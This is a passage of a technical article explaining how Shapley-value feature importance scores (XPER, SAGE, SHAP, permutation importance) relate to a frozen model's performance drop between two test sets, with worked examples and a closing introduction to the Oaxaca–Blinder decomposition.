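# Explaining a drop in model performance between two test sets by changes in feature importance

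## One model, two test sets, and what an importance score measures

A predictive model takes the values of several input variables, called features, and predicts another variable, called the label. For instance, a lender's model may take a loan applicant's age, income and loan amount and return a probability of default. Developers fit the model to training data and then measure how well it predicts on a test set, a separate collection of cases with known labels. Feature importance scores divide this measured performance among the features. A high score means that the feature contributes a lot to the model's accuracy on that test set.

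Analysts often use these scores to diagnose a drop in performance. They freeze a trained model, measure its performance on test set A, and later find that it performs worse on test set B, which may come from another year, hospital or bank branch. The performance change is the performance on B minus the performance on A, so a drop is negative. The analysts then compute importance scores on both sets. If the score of income has fallen while the others have held steady, they conclude that income is responsible for the drop. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on how the scores are computed.

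### What can differ when the model does not

Freezing the model settles one point at once. Two applicants with identical features receive identical predictions, whichever test set they belong to, so any difference in performance has to come from the data. The joint distribution of features X and label Y has two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

A change in the first factor is a covariate shift. Suppose the lender opens a branch in a university town. Its applicants are now younger, but applicants of the same age, income and loan amount default as often as before. Performance can still fall if the model fits young applicants poorly. A change in the second factor is an outcome shift. For example, unemployment might rise, and applicants with the same recorded features then default more often than they used to. Both shifts can happen together. Two finite test sets from the same distribution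 will also differ a little by chance, which may be enough to explain a small drop.

P(X) and P(Y | X) each involve all the features. The distribution of income is part of P(X), and the relation between income and default is part of P(Y | X). An importance score for income can change when either of these changes.

### Withholding features

Most importance scores are based on the idea that a feature matters if the model does worse without it. *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 existing methods use this idea but differ in three choices: how to remove a feature, which quantity to measure while removing it, and how to condense the results into one number per feature.

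Features usually can't simply be left out, because most models need a value for every input. One could train a new model on the remaining features, but it would be a different function from the one whose performance drop needs explaining. Hué, Hurlin and colleagues (2025) add in *Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance* that refitting on a subset of features can introduce errors, such as omitted-variable bias in a linear regression. For a frozen model, the natural approach is to keep the function unchanged and fill in the withheld features with values from reference data, usually the test set itself.

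A coalition is the subset S of features that stay visible while the analyst withholds the rest, R. The removal rule determines where the fill-in values come from. Under the marginal rule they come from the overall distribution of the withheld features:

F(x_S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

Under the conditional rule they come from the distribution of the withheld features among cases that share the visible values:

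F(x_S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

If income is visible and loan amount is not, the marginal rule combines an applicant's income with the loan amounts of arbitrary other applicants, including loans that nobody on that income would get. The conditional rule uses only loan amounts that occur at that income. This avoids implausible combinations but requires estimating a separate conditional distribution for every coalition, whereas the marginal rule needs only other rows of the data. The two rules coincide when the features are independent. *iSAGE* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2023), which calls the marginal rule "interventional" and the conditional rule "observational", points out that they produce significantly different explanations when features are correlated.

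The quantity measured here is performance, and it helps to use metrics for which higher is better. Hué and colleagues therefore recommend minus the mean squared error (MSE) rather than the MSE. Measuring performance for every coalition produces a game in the sense of cooperative game theory, which is a function v that gives each coalition S a value v(S). If D is the set of all features, v(D) is the model's ordinary performance on the test set. The baseline, v(∅), is its performance when the analyst withholds every feature.

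### A worked example on test set A

A model with two features is small enough to work through by hand. Let the frozen model be

f(x1, x2) = x1 + 3·x2

and let the labels on test set A follow

y = x1 + 3·x2 + noise,

where x1 and x2 are uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has mean 0, variance 10 and no relation to the features. Hué and colleagues use the same data-generating process as an illustration. The model has found the true relation exactly, so its only errors are the noise. The variance of the label is 1 + 9 + 10 = 20.

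Performance is the negative of the mean squared error (MSE), and removing a feature means replacing its value with a random draw from its marginal distribution. The replacement values, x1′ and x2′, have the same variances as the originals but are independent of the case being predicted. The error is y minus the prediction. Its terms are uncorrelated, so its mean square is the sum of their variances.

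| Visible features | Error that remains | Mean squared error | Performance v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | x1 + 3·x2 + noise − x1′ − 3·x2′ | 1 + 9 + 10 + 1 + 9 = 30 | −30 |
| x1 | 3·x2 + noise − 3·x2′ | 9 + 10 + 9 = 28 | −28 |
| x2 | x1 + noise − x1′ | 1 + 10 + 1 = 12 | −12 |
| x1 and x2 | noise | 10 | −10 |

Adding x1 to the empty coalition raises performance from −30 to −28, and adding it after x2 raises performance from −12 to −10, a gain of 2 in both cases. Adding x2 gains 18 whether it comes first or second. The order makes no difference in this example, so x1 gets a credit of 2 and x2 gets 18.

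Most models are less accommodating. Consider two features that carry exactly the same information, and let the removal rule be conditional. Whichever comes first brings the whole gain and the second adds nothing. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players, resolves this by averaging a feature's contribution over all orders in which the features can arrive. Each of the two duplicates would receive half the gain. For a model with d features the formula is

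φ_i(v) = Σ over all S ⊆ D∖{i} of [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The second bracket is the contribution of feature i when it joins coalition S. The first is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. With three features, the empty coalition has weight 1/3, each of the two single-feature coalitions 1/6, and the pair 1/3. With two features there are only two terms, each with weight 1/2, so in the example

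φ_1 = ½·2 + ½·2 = 2 and φ_2 = ½·18 + ½·18 = 18.

These are the importance scores of x1 and x2 on test set A.

### Four properties

The Shapley value has four properties that no other rule for dividing v combines, and they are the usual reason for choosing it.

- **Efficiency.** The scores sum to the value with all features minus the value with none: Σ φ_i(v) = v(D) − v(∅). In the example, 2 + 18 = −10 − (−30) = 20.
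- **Symmetry.** Two features that always contribute equally receive equal scores. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither, then φ_i(v) = φ_j(v).
- **Null player.** A feature that never changes the value scores zero. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φ_i(v) = 0.
- **Linearity.** The scores of a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of their scores. If v = Σ c_k·v_k, then φ_i(v) = Σ c_k·φ_i(v_k).

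Efficiency holds because, in any single order, each feature's contribution starts from the value the previous one reached. The contributions therefore sum to v(D) − v(∅), and so do their averages over orders. This sum is the model's improvement over the baseline. In the example, the improvement is 20 units, while the model's performance is −10.

The null-player condition applies to the game rather than directly to the model, so a feature that the function f ignores is not always a null player. Under the marginal rule it is one, because changing its value never changes a prediction. Under the conditional rule it may not be, because when the feature is visible, its value also affects the values filled in for hidden features correlated with it.

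Linearity holds because the weights in the formula depend only on the number of features and the size of the coalition, not on v. So when performance on a test set is an average over cases, a feature's score on the whole set is the average of its scores on the individual cases. The coefficients c_k can be negative, so linearity also applies to the game on test set B minus the game on test set A.

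### Two scores for performance

Two methods put this scheme to work on performance. The older is SAGE, short for Shapley additive global importance, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) introduced in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*. Its game is the reduction in loss relative to a constant guess, the model's mean prediction:

v(S) = E[ loss(mean prediction, Y) ] − E[ loss(F(X_S), Y) ]

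The empty coalition has a value of zero by construction, and the scores sum to the total reduction in loss. Covert and colleagues define SAGE with conditional removal, but their algorithm samples from the marginal distribution, an approximation they hope will become unnecessary.

XPER (explainable performance), a method from Hué and colleagues, works with a wide range of performance metrics, including monetary profit and loss. The worked example above is an XPER calculation. In a test sample of n cases, XPER replaces each case's withheld features with those of every case in the sample, computes the metric for each of the n² combinations, and averages the results. Withholding every feature breaks all connection between labels and features, so the baseline is the performance the same model would have if the two were independent. That baseline is 0.5 for the AUC, the probability that a classifier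 ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. In an example from the paper, an AUC of 0.78 splits into a baseline of 0.50 and contributions of 0.14, 0.10 and 0.04 from three features.

SAGE and XPER differ in one step. SAGE averages the predictions over the fill-in values and then takes the loss of that average, whereas XPER takes the loss of each filled-in prediction and then averages the losses. Under squared error, XPER's error for each coalition is therefore larger than SAGE's by the variance of the filled-in predictions. In the running example, this variance is 10 with nothing visible, 9 with only x1 visible, 1 with only x2 visible, and 0 with both. Removing it from XPER's errors gives SAGE performances of −20, −19, −11 and −10, so the SAGE scores are 1 for x1 and 9 for x2. In both methods, x2 accounts for nine tenths of the improvement, but the total improvement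 is 10 units over a constant guess for SAGE and 20 units over uninformative inputs for XPER. The exact factor of two between the scores is specific to this example, in which the model's coefficients are exactly right.

Hué and colleagues regard their baseline as the more meaningful one, and they checked its interpretation by simulation. They generated 4,000 cases from the process of the running example, fitted the model on 3,000 and tested it on the remaining 1,000. Their metric was R², the proportion of the label's variance that the model accounts for. The test R² of 0.5544 split into a baseline of −0.4761 and contributions of 0.0948 and 0.9357, close to the theoretical values of −0.5, 0.1 and 0.9. When they replaced x1 and x2 with two variables of pure noise, the fitted model's R² fell to −0.4538, near the baseline that XPER had estimated. It was negative because a model that makes widely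 varying predictions from irrelevant inputs does worse than a constant guess. The simulation confirms what the XPER baseline means but gives no reason to prefer that baseline to SAGE's, since a constant guess is also a sensible point of comparison. When comparing two test sets, using the same method, metric and removal rule on both matters more than the choice of baseline. R² adds a complication because, unlike minus the MSE, it is calculated by dividing by the label's variance, which may differ between A and B.

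Both scores are slow to compute exactly because each feature requires a comparison for every coalition of the other features. Hué and colleagues count 5,120 comparisons for ten features and 10,485,760 for twenty, so they use a sample of coalitions when there are many features. The SAGE algorithm samples random orders of the features, and the variance of its estimates is inversely proportional to the number of samples. In practice, an importance score for a large model is an estimate with a margin of error, and so is the difference between two such scores.

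Permutation importance is a related measure that takes less computation. It is the loss of performance when one feature's values are shuffled across the cases. This amounts to v(D) − v(D∖{i}) under marginal removal, which is just one of the contributions that XPER averages. Permutation importance also gives 2 and 18 in the running example, but the two measures generally differ in models with interactions between features.

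### Why ordinary SHAP scores measure something else

SHAP, the best-known Shapley method in machine learning, divides a prediction among the features. For a single case x, its game is v(S) = F(x_S), the model's output with the features outside S withheld. The scores sum to the difference between the prediction for x and the average prediction. In the running example, a case with x1 = 2 and x2 = −1 has a prediction of −1, the average prediction is 0, and the SHAP scores are 2 and −3. The calculation doesn't use the label, so the scores would be the same whether the true value of y was −1, which would make the prediction perfect, or 15.

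A formula that Hué and colleagues derive for a model with one feature shows how far the two kinds of score can come apart. Let s be the feature's SHAP score for a case, e the model's error on that case (label minus prediction), and V the variance of the predictions, whose mean is zero. With minus the squared error as the metric, the feature's contribution to performance on that case is

2·e·s + s² + V

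Two cases can have the same SHAP score, s = 2, and the same V = 1, but different contributions. If the label is 5, the error is 3 and the contribution is 12 + 4 + 1 = 17, because the feature moved the prediction towards the label. If the label is −1, the error is −3 and the contribution is −12 + 4 + 1 = −7, because the feature moved the prediction away from the label.

Analysts usually average the absolute SHAP values to get one score per feature for a whole data set. That average cannot be negative, so it cannot show that a feature harms performance. SHAP and XPER can also rank features differently and give them different shares of the total. Hué and colleagues compared the two methods on a model that predicts default on car loans, built from the records of 7,440 borrowers at an international bank. In XPER, the loan amount accounted for around 40 per cent of the model's AUC above the baseline,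 but it made up only 28 per cent of the total SHAP score. The car price had a share more than twice as large in SHAP as in XPER. These results come from one model on one proprietary data set, and the size of the gap will vary elsewhere, but the formula above gives no reason to expect the two methods to agree.

Prediction SHAP is still used to explain changes over time. *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams* (2026) proposes plotting SHAP values over time and showing them to an expert, who judges whether a change in machine data reflects a failure or new operating conditions. The model in that paper adapts to the new data, so a shift in SHAP values can reveal a change in the model's function. With a frozen model and fixed reference data, a case's SHAP values depend only on its features. An outcome shift that doesn't change the inputs therefore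 doesn't change the SHAP values, however far performance falls.

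## The view that the drop is a sum of importance changes

When importance scores add up to a model's performance on each test set, the changes in those scores should add up to the change in performance. An analyst who takes this view treats the difference between a feature's scores on the two test sets as that feature's contribution to the drop.

The view has several advantages. It accounts for the whole drop. It works for any model and almost any metric, and the analyst doesn't have to retrain anything, draw a causal diagram or know in advance how the data changed. Gains and losses keep their signs, so a feature that became more useful can offset one that became less useful. Two hospitals or bank branches can each run the calculation on their own records and exchange only the resulting scores.

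### The identity

Let v_A and v_B be the games on the two test sets, with D again standing for the set of all features. Efficiency, applied once to each test set, gives

v_A(D) = v_A(∅) + Σ φ_i(v_A)

v_B(D) = v_B(∅) + Σ φ_i(v_B)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

v_B(D) − v_A(D) = [v_B(∅) − v_A(∅)] + Σ [φ_i(v_B) − φ_i(v_A)]

or, in words:

performance change = change in baseline performance + sum of changes in importance scores

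The proof requires no assumption about why the test sets differ, so the equation holds whether the cause is a covariate shift, an outcome shift, both, or chance.

The proof also uses only one property of the Shapley value, efficiency, so any rule whose scores sum to v(D) − v(∅) on each test set satisfies the identity. For example, a rule could credit the model's entire improvement over the baseline to whichever feature comes first in the alphabet. If that feature is age, its score changes by exactly the performance change minus the baseline change, and the identity holds. An exact sum therefore confirms the arithmetic but gives no reason to believe the individual shares.

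### Two invented examples

Hué and colleagues recommend their XPER scores for this kind of comparison and give two examples. In one, a model has an AUC of 0.85 on one subset of the test data and 0.65 on another. In the other, the AUC is 0.90 on the training data and 0.78 on the test data. Such a drop is a typical sign of overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training cases that don't recur elsewhere.

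| Data | AUC | Baseline | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger subset | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Weaker subset | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Change | −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Training data | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Test data | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Change | −0.12 | 0 | 0 | −0.12 | 0 |

Hué and colleagues attribute the weak performance in the first comparison only to x1 and the overfitting in the second entirely to x2. They also suggest using such comparisons to select variables, keeping only those whose importance persists on validation data.

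They invented all of these numbers, so the table shows how to read a decomposition but is no evidence that the reading is correct. Only one score changes in each comparison, whereas scores estimated from real data will all change at least slightly, and the analyst has to decide which changes exceed the margin of error. Hué and colleagues describe statistical inference for XPER as a challenge. One option is bootstrapping, which repeats the calculation on resampled data, but they warn that it takes a lot of computation.

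### What linearity adds

Instead of comparing two reports, an analyst could explain the change directly. For every coalition S, she would measure how much the model's performance differs between the test sets when it can see only the features in S. The result is the difference game:

w(S) = v_B(S) − v_A(S)

The value of w for the full set of features is the performance change, and its value for the empty set is the change in the baseline. The Shapley values of w divide the rest of the performance change among the features.

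Linearity guarantees that this gives the same answer as subtracting the two reports. The difference game is a weighted sum of two games, with weights 1 and −1, so

φ_i(w) = φ_i(v_B) − φ_i(v_A)

Each change in a score is therefore itself a Shapley value. This result is stronger than the identity, which concerns only the total, and many rules that satisfy the identity produce changes that are not Shapley values.

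A case with two features is enough to prove the point. Let the baseline be zero on both test sets, and let the other values be as follows:

| Visible features | Game A | Game B | Difference game |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| x2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| x1 and x2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

On test set A, each feature adds 0.2 whether it comes first or second, so both Shapley values are 0.2. On test set B, x1 adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 if it comes second, which averages to 0.15. x2 adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 if it comes second, which averages to 0.25. From A to B, the Shapley value therefore changes by −0.05 for x1 and +0.05 for x2. In the difference game, x1 adds −0.1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, and x2 adds 0 if it comes first and +0.1 if it comes second. The averages are again −0.05 and +0.05.

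Suppose a rule splits the total in proportion to what each feature achieves alone. On test set A, it gives each feature 0.2. On test set B, the solo values are 0.1 and 0.2, so x1 gets a third of 0.4 and x2 gets two thirds, or 0.133 and 0.267. Subtracting the test set A values gives changes of −0.067 and +0.067. In the difference game, however, the total is zero, so both features get zero. The proportional rule satisfies efficiency each time, but its result depends on whether the analyst subtracts before or after splitting.

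| Rule | Changes by subtraction (x1, x2) | Shares of the difference game (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | −0.05, +0.05 | −0.05, +0.05 |
| Proportional to solo values | −0.067, +0.067 | 0, 0 |
| Fixed order, x1 first | −0.1, +0.1 | −0.1, +0.1 |

The last row shows a rule that always adds x1 before x2 and credits each feature with what it adds at that point. This rule is efficient and linear, but its changes are twice as large as the Shapley changes, so linearity alone doesn't single out the Shapley value. The argument for preferring the Shapley value to a fixed order is symmetry, since nothing in the data justifies adding x1 first.

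In this example the model's performance is 0.4 on both test sets, but both Shapley scores changed. The score of x2 rose even though the model's performance with x2 alone stayed the same. Only the performance with x1 alone fell. Because x1 now adds less when it is added first, x2 adds more when it is added second. Importance scores can therefore change without any drop in performance, and an analyst who looked only at the scores might search for a fault in x1 that has not reduced the model's performance.

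### When the baseline moves

When performance is measured by the AUC, the changes in the feature scores account for almost the whole drop, because the baselines of the two test sets nearly cancel. The baseline is the AUC the model would have if the features were unrelated to the label. The model's scores for positive and negative cases would then come from the same distribution, so a randomly chosen positive case would be equally likely to rank above or below a randomly chosen negative one. The baseline is therefore 0.5, regardless of how common positive cases are or how the features are distributed. Estimates from finite samples differ from this only slightly. In one simulated test set of 300 cases, Hué and colleagues estimated a baseline of 0.4984.

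Other metrics have baselines that depend on the test set. The following table gives XPER baselines. The entries for negative MSE and R² assume that the average prediction equals the average label.

| Metric | Baseline | What moves it |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.5 | Only sampling error |
| Precision (correct share of predicted positives) | Share of positive cases | How common positives are |
| Sensitivity (share of positives detected) | Share of cases predicted positive | How often the model predicts a positive |
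| Minus the MSE | −(label variance + prediction variance) | Either variance |
| R² | −(prediction variance ÷ label variance) | The ratio of the variances |

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, has a baseline that depends on how common positives are and how often the model predicts them. Suppose a lender's model predicts default for 10 per cent of applicants. If 20 per cent default, random agreement between predictions and labels gives a baseline accuracy of 0.1·0.2 + 0.9·0.8 = 0.74. If 40 per cent default, the baseline is 0.1·0.4 + 0.9·0.6 = 0.58. That is a drop of 16 percentage points, none of which is attributed to any feature.

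The running example shows how much this can matter. The frozen model, f = x1 + 3·x2, had the coefficients exactly right on test set A. On test set B, let the true coefficient of x2 fall from 3 to 1:

y = x1 + x2 + noise

Everything else stays the same, including the distribution of the features and the noise, so this is an outcome shift that involves x2 alone. With both features visible, the error is now noise − 2·x2, and the mean squared error is 10 + 4 = 14. With only x2 visible, a random value replaces x1, which adds 2 and gives 16. With only x1 visible, the error is x2 + noise − 3·x2′, where x2′ is the random replacement for x2, and the mean squared error is 1 + 10 + 9 = 20. With neither visible, the mean squared error is the variance of the label plus the variance of the predictions, 12 + 10 = 22. The feature x1 therefore contributes 2 in either order, as before, while x2 contributes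 6 instead of 18.

| | Minus the MSE on A | Minus the MSE on B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −30 | −22 | +8 |
| x1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| x2 | 18 | 6 | −12 |
| Performance | −10 | −14 | −4 |

The decomposition correctly attributes the drop to x2 and none of it to x1, but it assigns x2 a loss of 12 when the model has lost only 4. The difference arises because the weaker effect of x2 has reduced the variance of y from 20 to 12, so even a model with uninformative inputs makes smaller errors, and the baseline has improved by 8. The same change in x2's coefficient caused both the loss of 12 and the baseline's improvement, but the Shapley value attributes only the loss to x2 and leaves the improvement unattributed to any feature.

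SAGE gives the same changes in importance, 0 for x1 and −12 for x2. The scores for x1 and x2 are 1 and 9 on test set A, and 1 and −3 on test set B. The negative score means that the model would do better on B if x2 were hidden and replaced by its average. Because the scores sum to the improvement over a constant guess, an analyst explaining the drop still has to add the change in the constant guess's performance, which rose from −20 to −12.

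The factor of three is not a constant. Hué and colleagues derive a formula for minus the MSE of a linear model with uncorrelated features. Each feature's score is twice its coefficient in the model times its covariance with the label. In this example, if the true coefficient of x2 on test set B is b, the covariance of x2 with the label is also b, and the changes are:

change in performance = −(3 − b)²

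change in the score of x2 = −6·(3 − b)

change in the baseline = 9 − b²

A small shift makes the mismatch much worse. If b is 2.9, performance falls by 0.01, the score of x2 falls by 0.6 and the baseline rises by 0.59. The score falls sixty times as much as performance because the score is proportional to the coefficient, whereas the loss of performance grows with the square of the error.

The sign of a score change can also be misleading. If b is 4, the model underestimates the effect of x2, and performance falls by 1. Yet the score of x2 rises by 6, because x2 now has a stronger relation with the label and the model captures part of it. The baseline falls by 7, so the identity still holds (6 − 7 = −1). An analyst who reads the scores in the usual way, by looking for features whose scores have fallen, would find none, even though the drop is wholly due to a change in how the label depends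 on x2.

A metric with a fixed baseline, such as the AUC, avoids this difficulty. But the AUC depends only on the order in which the model ranks cases, so it can miss errors in the predicted probabilities. If every applicant's risk of default doubled while their order stayed the same, the predicted probabilities would be far too low, but the AUC might hardly change.

Baseline changes also matter with real data. *The Anatomy of Machine Learning-Based Portfolio Performance* (Goulet Coulombe, Rapach and colleagues, 2025) used Shapley values to divide a stock portfolio's performance among 207 company characteristics, sorted into 20 groups. The portfolio bought the fifth of stocks that a machine learning model forecast to do best and bet against the fifth forecast to do worst. One performance metric was the Sharpe ratio, an investment's average excess return divided by its volatility. The baseline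 was the performance of the whole stock market, on the grounds that an investor without predictors would hold the market.

| | 1973–2002 | 2003–2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (market portfolio) | 0.30 | 0.77 | +0.47 |
| Risk characteristics | 0.60 | 0.04 | −0.56 |
| Momentum characteristics | 0.27 | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Other 18 groups together | 1.21 | 0.22 | −0.99 |
| Sharpe ratio of the portfolio | 2.38 | 0.95 | −1.43 |

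The contributions of the 20 groups fell by 1.90 in total, considerably more than the portfolio's Sharpe ratio did, because the market did better in the later period. The contribution of the risk characteristics, such as a stock's volatility, fell by an amount equal to 39 per cent of the portfolio's drop but 29 per cent of the total decline in the contributions. Both percentages are correct, but readers may misunderstand either one if a report doesn't mention the baseline. Unlike in the frozen-model case, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues retrained their model every month, so part of the change in each contribution may reflect a change in the model rather than in the stock market.

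### Where linearity stops

Linearity applies to sums and differences of games. It does not carry over to every calculation that an analyst might perform with the scores.

Ratios are the commonest source of trouble. In the coefficient example, the label variance by which R² divides is 20 on test set A and 12 on test set B. The XPER scores for R² are as follows:

| | R² on A | R² on B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
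| Baseline | −0.50 | −0.83 | −0.33 |
| x1 | 0.10 | 0.17 | +0.07 |
| x2 | 0.90 | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| Performance | 0.50 | −0.17 | −0.67 |

The columns still add up, apart from rounding, and the changes are still the Shapley values of a difference game, the R² game on B minus the R² game on A. But no common factor converts the changes in minus the MSE into the changes in R². The R² score of x1 rose by two thirds, although neither x1 nor its contribution to the squared error changed. The baseline improved by 8 under minus the MSE but worsened by 0.33 under R², because the predictions vary as much as before while the label varies less.

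Hué, Hurlin and colleagues state in *Appendices to “Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance”* that the R² baseline of a linear model equals minus its R². This is correct for test set A, where the baseline is −0.50 and R² is 0.50. But the equality depends on the model's coefficients matching the test data, and they don't match test set B, where the baseline is −0.83 and R² is −0.17. The equality can therefore fail when performance drops between test sets, which is what the comparison is meant to explain.

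Percentages cause a similar problem. Hué and colleagues generally report each XPER score as a share of the model's performance above the baseline. These shares make it easy to compare features on one test set, but they always sum to 100 per cent, so their changes between test sets sum to zero. In the coefficient example, the share of x1 rises from 10 to 25 per cent and the share of x2 falls from 90 to 75 per cent, so x1 appears to have become more important only because x2 contributes less. The shares also don't show that performance has dropped, so the analyst needs the scores in the units of the metric.

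Linearity also lets an analyst trace a change to individual cases. If performance is an average over cases, and the withheld features are always filled in from the same reference data, each case has its own game that doesn't depend on which test set it belongs to. A change in a feature's average score must then come from a change in the cases. Suppose income contributes 1 unit on average for students and 5 units for other applicants on both test sets. If students make up 10 per cent of test set A and 40 per cent of test set B, the overall score of income falls from 4.6 to 3.4. Splitting the averages by group shows that the whole change comes from the mix of applicants.

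This no longer works when the reference data change with the test set, as they do in XPER by default. An identical person with the same outcome can then receive a different score on B. The difference between the two averages is still exact, but part of it may come from the fill-in values rather than the cases themselves.

Metrics that compare cases with each other have the same limitation even if the reference data stay fixed. For example, a borrower who defaults adds more to the AUC when the model ranks her above a larger share of the borrowers who repay, so her contribution depends on who else is in the test set.

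The Sharpe ratio is not an average over months either. In the portfolio results, the annual mean return was 29.74 per cent over the first 360 months and 11.29 per cent over the remaining 228. Weighted by the number of months, these average 22.59 per cent, which matches, apart from rounding, the 22.58 per cent that Goulet Coulombe and colleagues report for the whole period. The same calculation for the Sharpe ratio gives 1.83, slightly above the actual 1.80. Linearity therefore does not guarantee that the feature contributions for the whole period are a weighted sum of those for its parts.

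### Scores that do not sum to the drop

Many analysts who compare feature importance on two test sets use whatever scores their software provides instead of XPER or SAGE. Most of the scores they use have no mathematical identity connecting them to the drop.

Permutation importance measures each feature's contribution only when it is added last, so the contributions don't build up step by step from the baseline. In the two-feature games above, the permutation scores on test set A are 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 for both features. On test set B they are 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 for x1 and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for x2. The changes are 0 and +0.1, which sum to 0.1 although performance hasn't changed. Adding a constant to the sum of the scores, 0 on test set A and −0.1 on test set B, would make each total equal the model's performance. But this constant would be chosen only to make the totals match and would not be the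 model's performance in any condition.

The sum works in special cases. In the coefficient example, the permutation scores equal the XPER scores because the model is linear and the features are uncorrelated. Hué and colleagues found a near match in a simulation of this kind, where the permutation scores for R² averaged 0.4053 and 1.4925 over 1,000 runs and the XPER scores averaged 0.4059 and 1.4930. They point out that the sum of permutation scores has no particular meaning outside such restricted cases. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues likewise note that neither permuting a predictor nor fixing it at a neutral value yields an exact decomposition.

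Leave-one-out retraining, also known as feature ablation, measures a feature's importance by training a model without it and comparing that model's performance with the full model's. A further disadvantage of this method, as Covert and colleagues observe, is that two perfectly correlated features both look unimportant, no matter how predictive they are. Suppose a lender records both monthly and annual income. A model trained without one can rely on the other, so both features have an importance of zero on test set A. If the relation between income and default breaks down in test set B, all the models get worse together, and both scores are still zero. The importance changes therefore sum to zero, however large the drop is.

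SHAP scores also fail, in their case because they ignore the label. In the coefficient example, every mean absolute SHAP score stays the same while the mean squared error rises from 10 to 14. Taking absolute values also destroys linearity. A feature that raises half of the predictions by 2 and lowers the other half by 2 has the same mean absolute SHAP score, 2, as a feature that raises them all by 2. Even when the predictions change, the differences in mean absolute SHAP needn't sum to any meaningful quantity.

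Keeping the signs restores an exact sum, but of a different quantity. If both test sets use the same reference data, the average prediction from which SHAP measures each case cancels in the subtraction, leaving

sum of changes in mean SHAP = mean prediction on B − mean prediction on A

If each test set supplies its own reference data, the mean SHAP scores sum to zero on both sets, so their changes also sum to zero. The changes don't sum to the change in performance in either case.

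The two quantities are easy to confuse, as *DriftGuard* (Alam, Rahman and Sadeqa, 2026) shows. It combines several methods for detecting when a retail demand forecast has gone wrong, diagnosing the cause and retraining the affected models. To diagnose the cause, Alam et al. subtract each feature's average SHAP score in a stable baseline period from its average after the change. They write that features with large positive differences "indicate drivers of increased error". But their SHAP formula defines the value of a coalition as the model's output with those features, so the scores measure contributions to the forecast, not to its error. A positive difference means only that the feature's average contribution to the forecast has risen.

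In one of their own test scenarios, demand for a product suddenly falls by 20 per cent. The model's inputs include past sales, prices and calendar information, none of which reflects the new level on the first day after the fall. Suppose the model correctly forecast 100 units before the fall and still forecasts 100 when customers buy only 80. The error has risen from 0 to 20, but the SHAP scores haven't changed. As the lower sales enter the record, the forecast falls to, say, 85. The SHAP scores of the past-sales features have now fallen by 15 in total, and the error has shrunk to 5. The large differences in SHAP scores therefore appear as the forecast improves, and they are negative. A large positive difference would coincide with a growing error if the forecast rose and demand did not, but it would be a sign that the model was keeping up if demand had risen too. The SHAP calculation can't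 distinguish these two cases because it doesn't use actual sales.

This doesn't undermine the rest of the system. Alam and colleagues report that it detected 97.8 per cent of the changes they introduced, with an average delay of 4.2 days, and their detection methods don't depend on SHAP. They choose which products to retrain using the increase in each product's percentage error. They evaluated detection, forecast accuracy and cost, but not whether the diagnosis identified the right feature. They could explain the error itself by replacing the forecast in the SHAP formula with minus the absolute forecast error. The differences between the two periods would then sum to the change in performance, less any change in the baseline.

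## The view that the drop should be attributed to changed distributions

A frozen model's performance can drop only if the data change, so some researchers want an explanation of the drop to list what changed and how much each change contributed. They divide the drop among distributions, such as the age distribution of loan applicants or the relation between income and default.

Proponents of this view also doubt that importance scores can explain what went wrong. In *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) note that Amazon SageMaker and Google Vertex AI offer tools to monitor feature attributions and treat changing scores as a sign of possible degradation. They object that it is unclear when such a change reliably signals a real drop, and that the change does not explain the drop.

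The reason for the drop matters because it determines the remedy. Decker and colleagues point out that retraining may be unavoidable when the relation between inputs and labels has changed, but it won't fix a defective sensor. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, describe the usual responses. For a covariate shift, developers retrain the model on the original data, reweighted to resemble the new population. For an outcome shift, they collect more labelled data from the new population.

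### The Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition

The idea is older than machine learning. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to decompose the difference between two groups' averages in 1955. The economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a version in 1973. Oaxaca wanted to explain the wage gap between men and women.

Suppose an economist fits a separate linear regression of wages on years of schooling in groups A and B. Let b be the extra wage per year of schooling, a the intercept and x̄ the average schooling. A regression line passes through the averages, so a group's mean wage is a + b·x̄. The gap between the groups is then

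mean wage in B − mean wage in A = b_A·(x̄_B − x̄_A) + x̄_B·(b_B − b_A) + (a_B − a_A)

The first term is the effect of different schooling at group A's rate of pay. The second is the effect of different pay for the same schooling. The third covers differences unrelated to schooling. With several features, each has its own version of the first two terms.

Suppose group A averages 12 years of schooling and earns $2 an hour for each year, while group B averages 10 years and earns $1.50 for each. With intercepts of zero, the mean hourly wages are $24 and $15, a gap of −$9 (B minus A). The difference in schooling accounts for 2·(10 − 12) = −4 of this gap, and the difference in pay per year of schooling accounts for 10·(1.5 − 2) = −5.

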